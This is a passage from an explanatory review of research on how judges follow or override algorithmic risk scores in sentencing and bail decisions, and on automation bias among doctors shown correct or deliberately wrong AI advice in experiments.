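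Judges consider more than risk at sentencing, and other officials also influence the outcome. In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, explain that legislators wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. The state's sentencing commission set a cutoff that picked out the 25% with the lowest risk. If a defendant scored below it, a box on the front sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" was ticked. The tick was a recommendation for diversion, which meant probation or another sentence outside jail, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise have gone to prison. To find the score itself, a judge had to look through the worksheets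 behind the front sheet.

Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the recommendation to divert affected sentencing by comparing people just below and just above the cutoff, as Albright did in Kentucky. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one, and they diverted 16% of the defendants who had none.

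Virginia's judges could ignore the box without giving a reason. The state's sentencing guidelines give a range for each case, and a judge who goes outside it must explain why in writing. A tick in the box added diversion to the range but kept the original sentence in it, so a judge could send a low-risk defendant to prison and still comply. Judges stayed within the guidelines in about 80% of cases. A range is easier to satisfy than a single recommendation, so the gap between 80% and 44% doesn't cleanly measure the effect of requiring reasons, but it fits the idea that judges dislike explaining a departure. Kentucky's judges, who had to give a reason for an override, also responded strongly at first.

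Although the recommendations affected individual sentences, the overall rate of incarceration for nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges must have become stricter with people who had no tick, as if its absence were a warning. The reverse happened with Virginia's separate tool for sex offences. A high score allowed judges to give longer sentences by raising the upper end of the guideline range by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score left the range unchanged. Yet after the tool was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%.

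Stevenson and Doleac think the most likely reason is that a low score protects judges from blame. Several judges told them that it gives them a second opinion to point to if someone they treated leniently reoffends. The tool ranked offenders against each other without giving anyone's probability of reoffending, so it could not easily have taught judges that sex offenders as a group were less dangerous than they had thought. But a judge who had assumed that nearly every sex offender was dangerous might still have learned something from seeing that most of them had no box ticked. There were also few cases, since sex offences made up only about 3% of felony convictions.

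### Who received leniency

Virginia's judges most often spared young defendants. The nonviolent tool added 13 points for being under 30, but only 9 for five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison. Courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that immature people are less to blame for what they do. Among defendants with the same score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. They also favoured women and people without jobs.

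After the tool's introduction, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation, so judges reduced the tool's effect on young people but did not eliminate it. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that judges were probably pursuing aims other than preventing crime. A judge can believe the prediction about a 20-year-old and still choose probation because she disagrees about what sentence it justifies.

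Race also predicted departures from the tool's advice. Among defendants the tool did not recommend for diversion, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Among those it did recommend, the difference was not statistically significant. The study found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps statewide, but its estimates could not rule out a moderate increase. The gap did widen in the courts where judges responded most to the tool.

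Stevenson and Doleac found no racial difference in judges' rejection of advice to be lenient, but another study did. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports that a researcher named Ho found judges disproportionately rejected recommendations for probation when the low-risk offender was Black. Black offenders received alternatives to jail 6% less often than similar offenders and served terms that averaged a month longer. Both studies found that judges used their discretion less generously for Black defendants, but Stevenson and Doleac found this when judges were lenient without being advised to be.

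Virginia's tool also appeared to lose influence over the years. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges did not find it useful, but its influence might equally have faded because new judges had less training in it or because prosecutors stopped mentioning it in plea negotiations.

### New York City's unheeded recommendations

*Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) covers the largest set of recent decisions, 251,917 that New York City judges made at defendants' first court appearance between 2021 and 2023. The city's tool predicts only whether a person will return to court, because New York law does not let judges set bail on the ground that someone is dangerous. It recommends release on recognizance, meaning release without bail or supervision, for anyone likely to return.

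| Charge | Share recommended for release | How often judges followed that recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |

In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time. Nearly 30% of defendants received neither unconditional release nor bail or detention, and most of them presumably went home under supervision.

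The tool recommended release at almost the same rate for people charged with violent and nonviolent felonies because a violent charge does not make a person less likely to return to court. Judges treated the two groups very differently. They may have been mistaken about who returns, or they may have been considering danger, which the law excludes but which is hard to ignore when the charge is armed robbery. The law is not entirely clear on this point. It tells judges to choose the conditions needed to secure a return to court, but since 2022 the factors they must consider have included whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

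Judges also gave extra weight to facts that the tool had already counted, such as earlier convictions and unstable housing. A judge who holds old convictions against someone recommended for release is counting them twice, because the score already includes them. This partly explains a racial difference in release rates. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, judges released 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. The 17-point gap between white and Black defendants shrank to 9 points once Goh and colleagues controlled for criminal history, housing and other factors.

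These figures show how often judges and the tool agreed, but not how often they would have agreed if judges hadn't seen its recommendation, because nobody withheld the recommendation at random. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that judges may not have considered the tool at all, and the differences between boroughs give some support to that possibility. Bronx judges followed 72% of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. For most charges, Bronx judges were also the most likely to release people whom the tool had not recommended for release. A general preference for release would explain both patterns, even if the judges never read the scores.

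### What the reviews and experiments add

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise two reviews that combine earlier court studies. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that courts using risk tools locked up fewer people, with an odds ratio of 0.63. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. If a court would lock up 50% of defendants without a tool, a ratio of 0.63 implies that it would lock up about 39% with one. Reoffending was also slightly lower, with an odds ratio of 0.85.

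A fall from 50% to 39% would be sizeable, but the evidence for it is weak. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias. Courts also rarely adopt a risk score without changing other policies at the same time. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County in North Carolina released more defendants after it adopted the PSA in 2014, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county had also changed other bail policies and had already been using a different risk tool.

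Averaging across places also confuses whether judges follow the tool with whether it makes them more lenient. The PSA raised agreement by about six points in both Utah and Dane County. But the odds ratio for cash bail, the measure Viljoen and colleagues use, was about 0.73 in the Utah trial and 1.02 in the interim Dane County data, which on its own would suggest that the PSA influenced judges only in Utah. The average effect on leniency depends on whether the tool is more lenient than the judges who receive it, so it cannot show how much attention they pay to the tool.

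Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affect racial and ethnic groups differently, though they too noted a shortage of good studies. Given the differences in Virginia and New York, this finding is better read as a sign that reliable measurements are lacking than as reassurance.

Experiments can control what people see, but most do not use judges. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict reoffending, and the participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), participants with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those without it but less accurately than the algorithm alone, so they would have done better by following the advice. The advice also affected predictions differently for Black and white defendants at high risk.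 The 7% is similar to the shifts in Dane County and Utah, but this may be a coincidence. The participants were predicting what a person would do, and they had no power over that person's liberty and no reason to fear bad press.

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave written cases to practising judges. Stevenson and Doleac report that risk information made these judges' sentences more unequal between richer and poorer defendants, possibly by bringing to mind negative stereotypes about poor people. This difference might not appear in an average across all defendants, since harsher sentences for one group can offset milder ones for another. Because the cases were invented, the judges had no victim, prosecutor or voter to answer to. The experiment is therefore better evidence that judges interpret the same kind of score differently for different people than of how much the scores would affect their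 decisions in court.

### What judges say, and who reaches them first

Some judges never use the scores. In Virginia, some said this was because nobody had trained them to use the tool, and others because their area had no diversion programmes, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy organisation. A recommendation for treatment instead of prison is of little use in a county that offers no treatment. Research by Garrett and colleagues, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, similarly suggests that judges are more likely to divert low-risk defendants where alternatives such as mental health treatment exist. Some of the apparent resistance to algorithms may therefore be due to a shortage of alternatives to prison.

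Other judges use a score when it supports a decision they need to defend. The Virginia judges who described a low score as a second opinion were talking about cases where they wanted to be lenient. Judges can do this sincerely. But court transcripts are a poor guide to how much scores matter, because a judge who mentions the score only when it agrees with her makes the tool seem more influential than it was.

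The people who advise judges can also determine whether a judge sees the algorithm's score. In Virginia, probation officers or prosecutors filled in the risk worksheets. About 30% of the cases that seemed eligible had no score, partly because some were ineligible for reasons the available records did not show. Staff at the sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that officials were less likely to complete the form when the prosecutor and the defence had already agreed on a specific sentence. Most felony convictions in the state came from guilty pleas, so prosecutors had at least as much say as judges in many of the decisions studied.

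Judges may also be following the prosecutor rather than the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true, a risk score could change a bail decision by changing what the prosecutor asks for, even if the judge never looks at the score. The score could also have no effect because the prosecutor asks for something else. Goh and colleagues suggest that different policies among the five district attorneys might explain some of the variation between New York's boroughs, though their study could not test this.

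### Is this over-reliance?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on the scores, citing the high rate of overrides and the fading influence of Virginia's tool. This is good evidence against the fear that judges will hand their decisions to a computer. In every setting described here, judges departed from the recommendation in a substantial share of cases, and in Utah and in New York's violent felony cases they did so more than half the time.

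Frequent rejections are weaker evidence against automation bias, because a judge who rejects half of all recommendations may still accept the other half without thinking. To detect that, researchers need cases in which the advice was wrong and the judge could have noticed. Such cases are rare in court research, partly because it would be unethical to give judges false scores about real defendants. The closest example is Bushway, Owens and Piehl's study of miscalculated sentencing guidelines, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite as evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. The study also suggests that judges can accept wrong advice without checking it, though that advice did not come from a risk score.

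Judges in Virginia may also have relied too much on the absence of a warning. They gave shorter sentences for rape after the state introduced a tool that could only recommend longer ones. They may have taken an empty box as a sign of safety, though it meant only that the person ranked below a cutoff. Or they may have seen it as protection from criticism, and perhaps judged the risk for themselves. The sentencing records don't show which explanation is right.

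The average effects are modest, but advice may have a much larger effect in close cases. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in Dane County for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending misdemeanour cases, one of them for attacking his fiancée. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. The official in charge, named Asmus, remarked that it was a close call and then said, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Most cases are not this close, and a recommendation is unlikely to change the outcome for a first-time shoplifter or a man accused of murder. Suppose that a quarter of cases could go either way. If showing the PSA changes the decision in six of every 100 cases, and all six are among those 25, it changes the decision in about one close case in four.

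## Are decisions better or worse when judges override the score?

A judge who overrides a risk score may be using information the score leaves out or reacting to noise, such as a defendant's face or a shocking case from the day before. Overrides make decisions more accurate only if the information helps more than the noise hurts, and ordinary court records are not enough to tell whether it does.

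### Why overrides are hard to grade

Because of the selective labels problem, court records show the outcomes of lenient overrides but not of harsh ones, in which a judge jails someone the tool would release. Estimating the missing outcomes from data on released defendants can mislead. Suppose 10% of the low-scoring defendants whom a judge released later committed misconduct. The low-scoring defendants she jailed might have been more dangerous, perhaps because she knew they had threatened a witness. If so, a researcher who assumed a 10% risk for them too would make the algorithm look better than it is.

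A judge may also override the score because she will accept less risk, even if she agrees with the tool about how risky each defendant is. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges probably still held the same views about who was dangerous, but a visible mistake had become more damaging to them, as the blame explanation predicts.

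### What lenient and strict judges reveal

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each gets 100 cases, and the lenient judge releases 90 people and the strict judge 80. Researchers know what the lenient judge's 90 did after release. They can remove the 10 with the highest risk scores, as if the algorithm had jailed them, and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If 10 people in the first group and 13 in the second later committed misconduct, the algorithm was better than the strict judge at choosing which 10 additional people to jail.

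The comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done. But it favors the algorithm, because the lenient judge had already used her private information to remove 10 people. It therefore tests an algorithm that works after a judge rather than one that replaces her.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a comparison of this kind in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the New York City study that started much of this research. They also simulated what would happen if a machine learning model chose whom to jail. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the model could cut failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more failures to appear. The first figure refers to missed court dates, though people often quote it as a fall in crime.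 The digest gives a smaller fall, 11.1%, for other crimes.

These gains come from simulations that compare the model with judges who worked without it. They show that predictions could have been better, but not whether a judge who has seen a good score does better or worse than the score alone.

### Mistakes that no preference can excuse

In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) points out that Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges, and so assumed that they all had the same aims and equally good private information. Rambachan tested New York's judges one at a time and allowed their aims and information to differ.

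The test detects when a judge has ranked defendants' risk in the wrong order. Suppose she releases some defendants with long records of missed hearings, and 40% of them fail to appear. She jails others of the same race with clean records. The results of more lenient judges show that at most 25% of those defendants would have failed to appear if released. Whatever level of risk she accepts, she should not have released the first group while jailing the second. Information that only she had cannot justify her decisions either, because the 40% is the failure rate among the people she chose to release.

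At least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. They reacted too little to the difference between predictably safe and predictably risky defendants, so their errors were concentrated at those two extremes. The other judges may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect.

The test allows for a judge treating defendants differently because of race, for example, but it assumes that she cares about past missed hearings only as a sign of future ones. If she thinks that people who have skipped court deserve less leniency whatever their risk, her choices could be consistent with accurate predictions. Rambachan shows that if every recorded fact may matter to a judge for its own sake, no pattern of decisions can prove that she predicted badly.

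### Each judge against the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who saw a risk score and could override it. They compared each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants, so that a judge would not look worse merely for being more lenient.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, and 136 of them (17%) commit misconduct. An algorithm that also had to release 800 people would pick those with the lowest scores. The judge released 700 of the algorithm's picks, and 106 of them committed misconduct. She jailed the other 100, so no one knows whether they would have committed misconduct if released.

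Other judges' records can be used to estimate how many of the 100 defendants the judge jailed would have committed misconduct if released. Suppose that, among defendants with equally low scores, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 13.2%, and judges who release 90% see 13.6%. A straight line through those points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%. So if all 800 defendants had been released, about 112 would have committed misconduct. The judge's records already account for 106 of them, which leaves about 6 among the 100 she jailed.

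In place of those 100 people, the judge released 100 with higher scores, 30 of whom committed misconduct. Her overrides therefore added 24 cases, or 3 percentage points. If 160 of all 1,000 defendants would have committed misconduct if released, she also did worse than chance, because releasing 800 people at random would have led to only 128 cases.

| Who picks the 800 people to release (invented figures) | Cases of misconduct | Rate |
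|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 112 | 14% |
| A judge who wants fewer releases than the tool recommends but keeps its ranking | 112 | 14% |
| The judge in the example | 136 | 17% |
| A judge with useful private information | 96 | 12% |
| A random draw | 128 | 16% |

The second row shows why the release rate has to be the same. If the tool recommended releasing 840 people and this judge released only the 800 it scored as safest, she overrode 40 recommendations without making any predictions of her own. The method correctly shows that her overrides made no difference to accuracy.

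### Ninety per cent did worse

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a random draw. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

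An early draft from 2022 has the same figures. The published version (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) keeps the 90%–10% split and still finds that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The exact figures of 2.4 points and 69% come from the 2023 working paper.

The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on random assignment. Without it, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98% because of the missing outcomes. The estimate also changes little with other ways of filling in those outcomes. When the economists extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, the share was still at least 87%.

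The comparison with chance is less certain, because the margin of error around the 69% runs from roughly 40% to nearly 100%. The comparison also depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the city had released everyone, which is lower than the 15.9% among those the judges did release. Because the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply a risk of only about 9% among the people they jailed. It would be very surprising if the jailed defendants were that much safer than the released ones. Within the margin of error, however, the risk among jailed defendants could have been as high as 20%, in which case the judges were choosing somewhat better than chance.

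Different aims probably do not explain the 90%. The city's law let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, and the result was almost the same (91%) when the economists gave more weight to costlier kinds of misconduct. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges tended to have smaller racial gaps.

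The 90% and Rambachan's 20% are compatible. Rambachan counted a judge only if no permitted aim could explain the judge's choices, while Angelova and colleagues took the legal aim as given and tested which judges achieved it.

The setting may have made it hard for judges to beat an algorithm. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. Judges who hear arguments from both sides may have better reasons to override, although in Dane County, where judges heard both sides, seeing the PSA made no measurable difference to their mistakes.

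### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar risk scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm had counted. Angelova and colleagues therefore tested whether private information explained the difference. They modeled each group's habits from the recorded facts and estimated how the judges would have done by following those habits in every case. The better judges did better than this estimate, so whatever made them depart from their habits was useful, while the other judges did worse than theirs.

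Some of the unhelpful information was in the written report. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, and less on race.

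The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates did not fall. Albright cited this drop as a sign that judges fear visible failures. But the judge who handled the violent case was usually not the one who had released the defendant, and the effect had disappeared by the fourth shift, so the reaction looks more like alarm than an attempt to avoid blame. Across all the judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white defendants.

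Better prediction may not fully explain why some judges did better. These judges set money bail less often and ordered supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions, more often. If supervision or treatment kept defendants out of trouble, some of the judges' success came from the conditions they set for the people they released. That would still support human discretion, but it would not show that these judges were better at spotting risk.

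A judge who did 1 point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases did, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between judges. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the study had only 62 judges, so this is weak evidence about police officers in general.

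### When judges follow the advice more often

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges by how often they released defendants whom a pretrial risk assessment tool recommended for release (*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, RAND). Fifteen per cent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, yet recidivism rates were no different among the defendants assigned to each group. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more.

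Because this comparison did not hold the release rate fixed, it is mainly evidence about leniency. If the two groups of judges had similar defendants, the stricter judges were jailing many people without any measurable gain in safety. That would be evidence against harsh overrides, but not much evidence about lenient ones, in which a judge releases someone the tool recommends detaining. Judges who rarely followed the advice often gave more weight than the tool did to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge, much as New York City's judges did.

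Harsh overrides can also prevent a reform from working. *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice* (2022) found little evidence that people spent less time in jail after a large county in the southeastern United States adopted a risk tool, largely because judges often departed from its recommendations.

### Should judges have to follow the score?

If most overrides make predictions worse, one remedy is to forbid them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm to decide whom to release, while releasing the same number of people, would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year in the city they studied. The tool recommended release for about 84% of defendants and judges released 83%, so making its advice binding would have left the number jailed roughly unchanged.

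A binding rule would have jailed different people, though, and most of them would probably have caused no trouble. The study's figures imply that about 29% of defendants whom judges released against the tool's advice later missed court or were arrested. The other 71% stayed free because a judge overrode the tool, and they did no recorded harm. A defender of the binding rule can reply that the judges jailed other people in their place, who were safer on average. That is a good reply if a night in jail is equally bad for everyone. But a judge who spares a single parent and jails someone without children may have predicted both risks correctly and decided that jail would do more harm to the parent. This city's law did not let judges consider that difference, but a legislature deciding whether to bind them could.

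How many people go to jail may matter more than who they are. Angelova and colleagues value the 300 prevented cases at $2.8 million a year. They estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, with a misconduct rate no higher than under the judges, and would be worth $58 million in earnings and government benefits. The comparison favours release somewhat because they used the lowest available cost for each type of offence. The estimate of what would happen if everyone went free is also shaky, as discussed above. Still, binding judges to a score does not settle how much risk justifies jail.

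A binding rule would also bind the judges who beat the algorithm. The weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points on average, while the better group lowered it by 1.5. The overall average was an increase of 2.4 points, which implies that the weaker group handled nearly 80% of cases. On these numbers, binding only the weaker group would cut misconduct by about 2.7 points, slightly more than the 2.4 from binding everyone.

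Requiring only the weaker judges to follow the algorithm is also hard, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the weaker ones reliably. Limiting the number of overrides would not single them out either, since they overrode the algorithm as often as the better judges did. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges what happened to the people they released, teaching them which private information is useful, and adding that information to the algorithm. They did not test these proposals.

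Rambachan's narrower rule automates only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where the New York judges made their systematic mistakes. In the study's 2022 draft, this rule never did worse than the judges and improved outcomes by up to 20%, on a measure that combined missed court dates with the number of people jailed. Replacing the same judges completely could make outcomes up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight the measure gave to jailing someone compared with a missed court date.

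All these comparisons assume that the score was calculated correctly. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child maltreatment hotline, where staff were more likely to override a recommendation when the system had miscalculated the score. If staff had to follow the score, someone else would have to catch those errors.

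## Do doctors follow algorithmic advice, including when it is wrong?

Researchers can give doctors false advice about old scans and invented patients, so there is direct evidence of automation bias in medicine but not in the courts. Most of this evidence comes from studies of image-reading software and diagnostic chatbots, and only a little from studies of risk scores.

### Planting wrong advice

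Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each image, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

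| Readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the advice was right. More experienced readers did somewhat better when it was wrong, but even the very experienced got more than half of those ratings wrong.

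The radiologists received advice on every image, so the study does not show how accurate they would have been without it. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If they would have rated 60% of the images correctly without advice, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 40 points.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers the AI failed to flag, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers for less time. The study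 was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

The experiment that tested advice most like a risk score is *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" as a percentage and a short interpretation. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each trainee saw only one of them. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, in 77.3% of cases with a sensible estimate and 45.3% of cases with a false one. Advanced trainees, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well with both (90.7% and 89.3%). When the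 estimate for a cancer was falsely low, early-stage trainees chose correctly only 48% of the time, compared with 92% when it was sensible. Each group had only ten trainees, and none of them saw an actual image.

Chatbots add another difficulty because they give a whole diagnosis in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations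 had no planted errors. Its top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These averages understate the harm in the cases with errors, because half of the cases had none. If scores fell only in the other half, they fell by about 23 points there. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Wrong advice still lowered the scores of physicians who had taken the course. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that the course was useless. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, another trial, tested whether a prompt alongside the advice could help.

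People can also accept advice they distrust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians on 21 invented cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right. They rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy, yet accepted half of them. They also rejected 16% of the right ones. Most participants were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses, and the researchers did not independently verify that the people recruited online were clinicians.

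Fear of blame probably explains little of this compliance, since no patient in these experiments could sue. The other possibilities are that the advice informed the doctors or that it saved them effort. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives some evidence for both. Trainee radiologists who changed a rating after seeing AI output were about as likely to say that it had shown them something they had missed as to say that they trusted it more than themselves. When trainees' confidence changed but their rating did not, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2021), described by Sánchez, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers said it came from a human expert as when they said it came from an AI.

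### Restraint, and what it costs

Doctors resisted wrong advice much better in a simulated intensive care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin, read its chart and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed them a recommended dose, which was dangerous for two of the six patients. The physicians said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give that dose automatically.

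Physicians in the study stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% also counts physicians who did not stop an unsafe dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then argued for the unsafe dose and changed the minds of only two physicians, both junior.

These results show that doctors can recognise bad advice, but the conditions made it easy because the unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time pressure, and the physicians knew that nobody had tested the system on current patients. The advice also influenced prescriptions more than the 83% figure reflects. Physicians changed their dose in 46% of cases after seeing the recommendation, and unsafe advice shifted their doses about as much as safe advice did, relative to the gap between the recommendation and their original dose. A physician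 could therefore block a dangerous dose and still prescribe something closer to it than she had first intended. The physicians whose doses shifted most after unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which on a real ward would give someone else a chance to catch the mistake.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant, saw an AI's rating and could then revise their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong in 5 of the 24 cases. When the AI was wrong, dermatologists who had first answered correctly kept their answer 86% of the time.

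The dermatologists also ignored most of the good advice. They corrected themselves in only 139 (10%) of the 1,384 cases where they had been wrong and the AI right, and they gave up their correct answer in 82 (14%) of the 569 cases where they had been right and the AI wrong. By this count they were slightly more likely to follow wrong advice than right advice, although they moved a little further along the scale towards advice that was right. Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, while following the AI every time would have given 79%.

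### Two mistakes in combining opinions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, explain why good advice may not help even when doctors use it. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Some readings came with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The AI's probabilities made the radiologists' estimates more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

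The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also wrongly treated it as independent of their own estimate, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

Suppose one patient in ten has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. That raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The AI also reports 25%, because it has detected the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing from the AI's estimate and should stay at 25%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and reaches 9 to 9, or 50%. If she also gives it too little weight, so that her second multiplication is by 1.7 instead of 3, she ends up at about 36%.

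Giving good information too little weight is still better than ignoring it, so underweighting alone cannot make advice harmful, but counting the same evidence twice can. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone. Rambachan's proposal to automate bail decisions only at the extremes of risk follows a similar logic.

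This experiment is more relevant to risk scores than most because the advice was a probability. A sepsis score and a nurse's impression also share much of their evidence, such as a fast pulse or a fever, so the nurse could make the same mistake by treating an alert as confirmation of what she had already noticed.

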